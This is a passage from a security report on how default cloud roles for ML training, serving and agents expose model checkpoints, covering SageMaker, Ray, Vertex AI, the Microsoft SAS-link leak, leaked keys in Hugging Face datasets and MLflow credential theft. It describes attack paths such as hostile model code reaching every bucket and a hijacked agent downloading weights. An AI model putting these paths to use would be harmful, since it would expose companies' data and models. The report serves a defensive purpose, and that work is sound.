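| Unit 42, 2024 | A model deployed on Vertex AI | The default account for serving predictions | The files of every model deployed in the project |
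| Unit 42, 2026 | An agent on Vertex AI Agent Engine | Agent Engine's service agent | Read access to every bucket in the project |

A service agent is an account that Google creates and manages so that one of its services can use a customer's resources. Google Cloud customers group those resources into projects, which are roughly like AWS accounts.

Aqua Security and Palo Alto Networks both sell products that find excessive permissions, so they have a commercial reason to publicise alarming defaults. Their results are still credible, because AWS changed several roles after Aqua reported them, and Google's documentation now describes much the same access that Unit 42 found for training jobs.

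### SageMaker's default role

Aqua's hostile model came from Hugging Face and ran under the execution role that quick setup had created. Hugging Face's library has a setting meant to block a model's own code, but it didn't stop this model's code because SageMaker ran that code separately. The code then altered scripts in every bucket that belonged to Glue, AWS's data-preparation service.

Write access made the role more dangerous than if it could only read checkpoints. An attacker could alter a script, and when Glue later ran it, the attacker's code would get that job's permissions as well. The malicious checkpoint files in the worked example pose the same problem, but this attack didn't need anybody to load a checkpoint. Aqua also found full S3 access on the default roles for Glue and for EMR, an AWS service for processing large datasets.

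AWS responded by limiting SageMaker's default role to the buckets created during setup. It also narrowed the EMR and Glue roles, and emailed affected customers that they needed to fix their existing roles. A company that set up SageMaker before the change and missed the email may still be running jobs under the old role.

The new default may not apply everywhere. In 2026, an AWS page still listed full S3 access among the policies that quick setup attaches in the European Sovereign Cloud. The page could be out of date, or that cloud could still use the old default. An administrator can check whether the role has `AmazonS3FullAccess` or any other policy that allows reads on `arn:aws:s3:::*`. Checking for other policies matters because the role that Aqua tested got its broad access from a custom policy.

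Quick setup also attaches a policy called `AmazonSageMakerFullAccess`. AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles* explains that the policy allows certain S3 actions, including reading, writing and deleting objects, on any bucket or object with `sagemaker` or `aws-glue` in its name. The bucket that quick setup creates has a name beginning with `sagemaker-studio`, so every role with this policy can open any checkpoint that a team saves there.

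A role with only this policy can't read the contents of a bucket called `example-models`, because the name doesn't match. The role can still list every bucket in the account, so it can see the names of all the company's runs.

When the team wants its jobs to read `example-models`, it can use a sample policy from AWS, but that policy allows reading, writing and deleting across an entire bucket. An administrator who adds it to a shared role recreates the opening example. AWS's first sample for training jobs is broader still, allowing reads and writes in every bucket. AWS then describes how to limit access to particular resources, and a team with valuable checkpoints should start with that option.

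Separate training roles don't help much if a job can also use the other roles. According to AWS, `AmazonSageMakerFullAccess` lets its holder pass any role in the account to SageMaker. Hostile code in a job with this policy could therefore start a second job under a different execution role, perhaps the one that can read the flagship model. Administrators should leave this policy off training roles or add an explicit deny that limits which roles a training role can pass.

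### Ray clusters on AWS

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads machine-learning work over many machines. Its AWS launcher creates a role called `ray-autoscaler-v1`, and Aqua found that the source code gives this role full S3 access. Aqua tried to contact Ray's security team but had received no response when it published.

Ray's current documentation states that machines in an AWS cluster still have full permissions by default for S3 and for EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines. The documentation describes this as "a good default for trying out Ray clusters" and explains how to substitute a narrower role. That description is fair for an empty test account, but in an account that holds 8,000 checkpoints, the first trial job can read and overwrite all of them.

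The role is attached to the machines, so every job on the cluster can use it. If a team replaces it with a role limited to one bucket, all the jobs lose access to the other buckets, but run-041 can still read run-052's checkpoints. The team could separate the two runs by giving each its own cluster and role, which is practical for long runs but tedious for short evaluations.

These settings apply only to clusters that a team starts with Ray's AWS launcher. When Ray runs on Kubernetes, its access depends on the identities of the pods and nodes, and the team can give each run its own service account.

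### Training jobs on Vertex AI

In the 2024 test, a user who could create custom training jobs needed no other permission to get access to every bucket in the project. Unit 42 reported that Google had fixed the specific problems it found, but didn't describe the changes.

Training jobs on the platform, which Google has since renamed Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, still have broad access by default. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* warns that permission to create custom jobs "effectively grants editor-level access" to services such as Cloud Storage. According to Google Cloud, training containers run as the Custom Code Service Agent unless the team specifies another account. A manager who lets researchers launch training jobs therefore also lets them read and change the project's checkpoints, possibly without realising it.

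The remedy is to attach a custom service account to each job. Google Cloud recommends this for companies that want to give different jobs access to different data, but it allows only 20 such accounts per project, region and service. The eight teams in the worked example could each have one, leaving 12 for sensitive models.

A large company cannot practically give each run its own account. At 200 new runs a day, a launcher would use up the 20 accounts in less than two and a half hours. With 1,400 runs active at a time, the company would need 70 combinations of project and region to give each its own account. It would do better to train on GKE, where each run's Kubernetes service account can have its own storage grants.

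Custom accounts also don't limit Cloud Storage access for batch inference, which runs a model over a large set of stored inputs. The platform uses its own service agent for that access, even if the team has attached a narrower account. A company that evaluates models this way should keep the inputs and results in a project without valuable checkpoints.

Moving the flagship model's bucket to a separate project is probably the easiest protection to add. The default access covers only buckets in the same project, and Google Cloud requires an administrator to grant the platform's service agents a role before they can read a bucket in another project. A team could make this change in an afternoon, long before it finishes building a broker. It would have to keep ordinary jobs out of the new project, because they would have the same default access there.

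Separate projects can help with deployed models too. The model that Unit 42 deployed in 2024 had a read-only identity that could still download every other model deployed in the project. These included adapters for large language models that Google's console didn't let users export. The files were copies in a project that Google managed, so even narrow rules on the customer's own buckets couldn't have protected them.

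According to Unit 42, Google has fixed this problem. Google Cloud now says the default account for serving predictions can read the model files that the platform supplies, and tells customers not to rely on it for anything else. This advice doesn't guarantee that the account can't read more. Unit 42 recommended keeping test deployments away from production models and letting very few people deploy models alongside sensitive ones.

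### Agents that share a project with checkpoints

Jobs that don't involve training can also expose checkpoints. For its 2026 test, Unit 42 built an agent, a program in which a language model decides which tools to use, and deployed it on Vertex AI Agent Engine. The agent's default identity could list and read everything in the customer's buckets. If a company ran a customer-support agent in the same project as its research, an attacker who took over the agent could download the company's flagship model.

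Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts the platform uses, and recommended that customers replace the default service agent with their own account. It also changed the process for deploying agents, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work. Unit 42 doesn't mention whether Google reduced the default agent's permissions. Google Cloud's current list of roles includes a similar service agent that can list and read stored objects, for a feature that lets models search a company's documents.

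Shparaga and Hasson (2026), of the security company XM Cyber, reported a related problem in *Double Agent* in January. They found that users with few permissions could take over more powerful service agents through either Agent Engine or the version of Ray that Google runs on Vertex AI. Cyber Security News reported that both routes began with read-only permissions and could end with access to Cloud Storage, and that Google considered the behaviour "working as intended". If that is Google's position, customers have little reason to wait for it to narrow the defaults.

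### Surveys of unused permissions

Surveys could in principle show how many companies keep these defaults. Most surveys of unused cloud permissions come from companies that sell tools for removing them, and the samples are often their own customers. These customers may be more careful than average, or may have bought the tool because their permissions were poorly managed. Few surveys report training jobs separately, so a high overall figure could mostly reflect old accounts and forgotten test systems.

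The results also depend heavily on what a survey counts. Suppose a role allows four actions (listing, reading, writing and deleting) on a bucket that holds 26,000 checkpoint files. The evaluation job from the opening example lists files, reads 17 of them and writes its results, so it uses three of the four actions but reads less than 0.1% of the files.

| What the survey counts | Allowed | Used | Unused |
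|---|---|---|---|
| Types of action | 4 | 3 | 25% |
| Buckets | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Checkpoint files the job can read | 26,000 | 17 | 99.9% |

Only the last row shows the problem. A survey that relied on AWS's default logs couldn't produce that row, because those logs omit reads of individual objects.

Excess access is even harder to detect when jobs share a role. Suppose 400 jobs use one role over three months, and each reads a different one of the company's 400 checkpoints. Together they use all of the role's read access, so even a survey that counts individual files would find nothing unused, although each job needed only one of the 400 checkpoints it could read. To measure this excess, a survey would have to compare each job's activity with its permissions, which requires logs that identify the job. Companies that use one role for everything are the least likely to have such logs.

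The study by Kazdagli and colleagues compared each user's permissions with what the user had opened, which makes it more informative than a single percentage. However, it is now four years old and counted human users' access by whole datastore. Its results for the eight companies also differed by a factor of more than 20, so even a perfectly accurate average would be little guide to any particular company.

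A more useful survey would take a random sample of training and evaluation jobs at each company and compare the number of checkpoints each job could read with the number it opened. It would report the median, the worst cases, and how many companies declined to take part. Companies could run the same check themselves fairly easily, since they already know which jobs they launched and which roles those jobs used.

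### The frontier labs' own clusters

The largest AI companies probably don't rely on quick setup for their main training runs. They employ specialists to build their clusters, who may have narrowed every job's access years ago, or may have kept a broad research role because hundreds of scripts depended on it. The tests of SageMaker and Vertex AI give little reason to think either is more likely.

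Smaller projects inside these companies are more likely to use the platform defaults. A research team trying out Ray, or a product team deploying an agent, could use a default role in an account that also holds copies of model weights. Whether this happens depends on where the company allows copies to go, which outsiders can't see.

The labs' published commitments leave out how many checkpoints a single job can read. A lab could publish the share of its checkpoints that a typical job can read, without revealing its policies or the names of its models. An outside auditor could check the figure by choosing a few dozen running jobs at random and using each job's credential to try to read a dummy file placed beside another run's checkpoint.

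## What incidents show about over-broad storage credentials

Published incidents show how much data a real credential exposed, but not how often such losses happen, because companies miss some leaks and don't disclose others. Published accounts also leave out thefts that a narrow credential prevented. None of the accounts below reports the theft of unreleased model weights. They are relevant to checkpoints because of how the credentials worked.

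Whether a narrower credential would have helped depends largely on how the attacker got access. An attacker who finds a key on a public website starts with only that key, while one who controls a server can use every credential the server can request.

### The link in Microsoft's model repository

Microsoft's AI research division shared image-recognition models through a public GitHub repository, which linked to an Azure download address containing a shared access signature. Readers needed access only to those public files, but the cloud security company Wiz reported in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that the signature gave access to the entire storage account. The account included 38 TB of private data, enough space for 38 checkpoints of 980 GB each.

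The private data included backups of two employees' computers, in which Wiz found passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees. Microsoft (2023) confirmed that the leak exposed the backups and messages, but said it exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. Both employees had left by then, so their passwords may no longer have worked, but Microsoft didn't explain how it ruled out a risk to other services.

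The signature also gave full control, so anyone with the link could delete or overwrite files. Because the models were in a pickle-based format, an attacker could have hidden code in one for users to download from a repository they trusted. Neither Wiz nor Microsoft reported any tampering.

The researchers first published the signature on 20 July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. The day after it expired, somebody replaced it with one valid until 6 October 2051. Wiz reported the problem on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft revoked access two days later, 1,069 days after the first signature appeared.

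An administrator inspecting the storage account would have had trouble noticing any of this, because the token was an account SAS. A user's browser creates this kind of token by downloading the account key and signing locally, so Azure keeps no record that it exists, and the account still looks private. Microsoft's scan of its public repositories found the address, but Microsoft wrongly marked the finding as a false positive.

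Neither company said whether anyone besides Wiz had used the link to open the private files. An investigator might not have been able to tell, because Azure records the details of token use only if an administrator has turned on logging for that account. By default, Azure keeps only summary figures, for up to 93 days, which is less than a tenth of the time the link was public.

### What a narrower link would have changed

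Several changes would have reduced the exposure, but they protect against different things:

| Change | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Read-only permission | Nobody could have altered or deleted files through the link, but all 38 TB would have remained readable |
| Access only to the models' container | The link would not have opened private data in other containers, but its holder could still have overwritten the models |
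| No replacement in October 2021 | The link would have worked for 442 days instead of 1,069 |
| A separate storage account for public files | Even an account-wide link would have opened only public files, though its holder could still have overwritten them |

A read-only link limited to the models would have prevented both the leak and the risk of tampering. A separate account for external sharing, which Wiz also recommends, is the best fallback because it protects the private data even if somebody chooses the wrong settings. For the same reason, a company that publishes some models and keeps others secret should store the two groups in different accounts.

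A link printed in public instructions would stop working almost immediately if it followed Microsoft's recommendation that every signature last an hour or less, with clients requesting new ones as needed. Wiz suggests user delegation signatures for time-limited sharing, but those last at most seven days. The team's first signature had an expiry date, and its replacement was set to last 30 years, perhaps because nobody wanted to renew it again. Microsoft also advises tying signatures to a stored access policy so that they are easier to revoke, but account signatures, the type used here, don't support such policies. For files that anyone may read, the team could have allowed anonymous downloads from a separate account without using signatures.

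Since the incident, Microsoft has expanded the detection it supplies to GitHub's secret-scanning service. The service previously flagged signatures that pointed to sensitive content, such as disk images and private keys, and now also flags those with excessive permissions or distant expiry dates. Microsoft says it also fixed the fault behind the false positive. These changes should shorten a similar exposure, but they work only after somebody has published the link. The prefix-scoped signatures that Microsoft introduced in 2026 make it easier to create a narrow link, but the person creating the link still has to choose that option.

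### Working keys in public datasets

Microsoft's researchers meant to publish their link, but many people publish credentials without realising it. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes how Truffle Security, which sells a tool for finding leaked credentials, scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face. The scan covered 187 million files and found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets. Truffle Security has a commercial reason to report a large number, but it checked that the credentials worked before counting them.

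Only about 5% of the credentials counted were AWS keys or Google service-account keys, the two kinds most likely to open a company's cloud storage. Of the 3,343 working AWS keys, 907 could list the buckets in their account. The researchers saw 8,676 buckets this way, holding at least 185 TB. They checked the settings of buckets in the largest accounts and found 51.7 TB in buckets that blocked public access.

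The checks don't establish that the leaked keys could reach the storage in these totals, although Ayrey presents it that way. The researchers looked at bucket settings and sizes without listing or opening any files. AWS has separate permissions for listing buckets, seeing their sizes and reading the objects inside. A key that reveals a 10 TB bucket may not open any of its files. Someone whose key can't list buckets may still be able to read from one if they already know its name. The number of keys that could read private files may therefore be higher or lower than 907.

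The 8,557 Google keys belonged to 3,811 projects. Of these, 1,926 were administrator keys for Firebase, Google's platform for building apps, and gave access to databases. One key had the Owner role, which gives control of nearly everything in a project. Ayrey doesn't break down the storage permissions of the rest, or report what any of the keys were meant to access.

Researchers have good reasons not to test a credential further. Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528* discusses another Azure signature that allowed reading, writing, deleting and listing. In a comment, Microsoft told other researchers that using such a token to access somebody else's data breaks the rules of its bug-reporting programme, and that they can report a suspicious token without trying it. This protects the owners' data, but it also means that outside researchers often know a credential works without knowing everything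 it gives access to.

The scan can't show how long the keys had been valid either. But it counted only credentials that still worked, which shows why lifetime matters. In one case, somebody pasted code containing an AWS key into a chatbot. The conversation ended up in a public dataset of chatbot conversations, and other datasets copied it about 18 times. The owner can cancel the key but can't recall the copies. A one-hour credential would almost certainly have expired before anyone published the dataset.

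Narrow scope can greatly reduce the damage from a leaked key that remains valid. In the worked example, a leaked key for a single run would expose 20 checkpoints, compared with 8,000 for the shared role. Someone who finds the key has no job or server from which to request a broader one. That protection fails if the exposed files contain other credentials, as the backups in Microsoft's storage account did, so teams should keep secrets out of checkpoint folders, including any configuration files saved beside the weights.

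The scan found 237 Hugging Face tokens with write permission. Anyone who obtained one could use it to replace files that other people download. Ayrey doesn't report how many of the cloud keys could open model checkpoints. The bucket names Ayrey mentions suggest backups, invoices, customer records and databases.

### Attackers who can request more credentials

In July 2026 an attacker stole cloud and cluster credentials at Hugging Face and used them to move into several internal clusters, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company revoked and replaced the affected credentials and tightened the rules for what its clusters accept. It didn't report narrowing any credential's access, or say what each one was meant to access or how long it was valid. An attacker with several credentials can use the broadest, so narrowing only some of them might have made no difference.

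The following month, attackers began exploiting a flaw in MLflow, an open-source tool that records the settings, scores and files from machine-learning experiments. Outsiders who could connect to an unprotected MLflow server could use it to contact internal addresses, including the metadata address that supplies a machine's cloud credential. Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026) reports that attacks started within hours after the flaw received its official identifier on 17 August.

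SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* quotes the security company watchTowr as saying that attackers were using a flaw in MLflow to steal cloud credentials. A watchTowr specialist told Cyber Daily that the evidence came from honeypots (decoy systems set up to attract attacks) and described attempts to extract credentials. This is strong evidence that attackers wanted the credentials, but weaker evidence of losses at real companies.

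Neither news report states what the attackers reached with the stolen credentials. Another expert told Cyber Daily that, as a possible worst case, thieves might get into storage and other services, depending on the stolen identity's permissions. Rescana's *Active Exploitation of MLflow SSRF Vulnerability (CVE-2026-64849) Enables Cloud Credential Theft* also warns of account compromise, but its summary describes what the flaw allows, not what any particular victim lost. No report appears to identify a bucket or model that the attackers opened.

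MLflow's design suggests what could be at risk. MLflow's *Artifact Stores* explains that the tool stores files from each run, including model weights, and that an administrator sets one storage credential for the whole server. That credential is meant to open the files of every run that uses the server, but it may open much more. AWS's *CreateMlflowTrackingServer*, the reference page for setting up AWS's managed MLflow, says the server's role should have `AmazonS3FullAccess`, which covers every bucket in the account. The news reports don't say that attackers targeted the managed version, but a team running its own server could easily give it the same permission.

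If the server's role could access only the bucket where MLflow keeps its files, an attacker would still get every model in that bucket but couldn't use the role to access the company's other buckets. To get this protection, the team has to narrow the machine's own role, even if MLflow uses a separate storage key from an environment variable.

Short credential lifetimes help less here than with a leaked key, because an attacker could keep requesting new ones until the operator installed MLflow 3.15.0, which fixed the flaw.

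A shared MLflow server can also undo the benefit of giving each run its own storage identity, even if nobody steals a credential. According to MLflow, when the server passes files between jobs and storage, its users can reach everything the server's role can open. Suppose run-041 can directly read only its own folder. If the run can also use the MLflow server without further restrictions, hostile code inside it could request run-052's model through the server.

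An operator can instead have jobs connect directly to storage with their own credentials. MLflow cautions that this "might not be a good practice for access and security governance". This makes sense if every job would receive the same broad key, but direct access is safer when each run already has a narrow identity. The server may still need some storage access, because MLflow's web interface can download files from S3 using short-lived links that the server signs. For the most valuable models, the team could record each checkpoint's location in MLflow without storing the weights there, and give the server's role no permission to read them.
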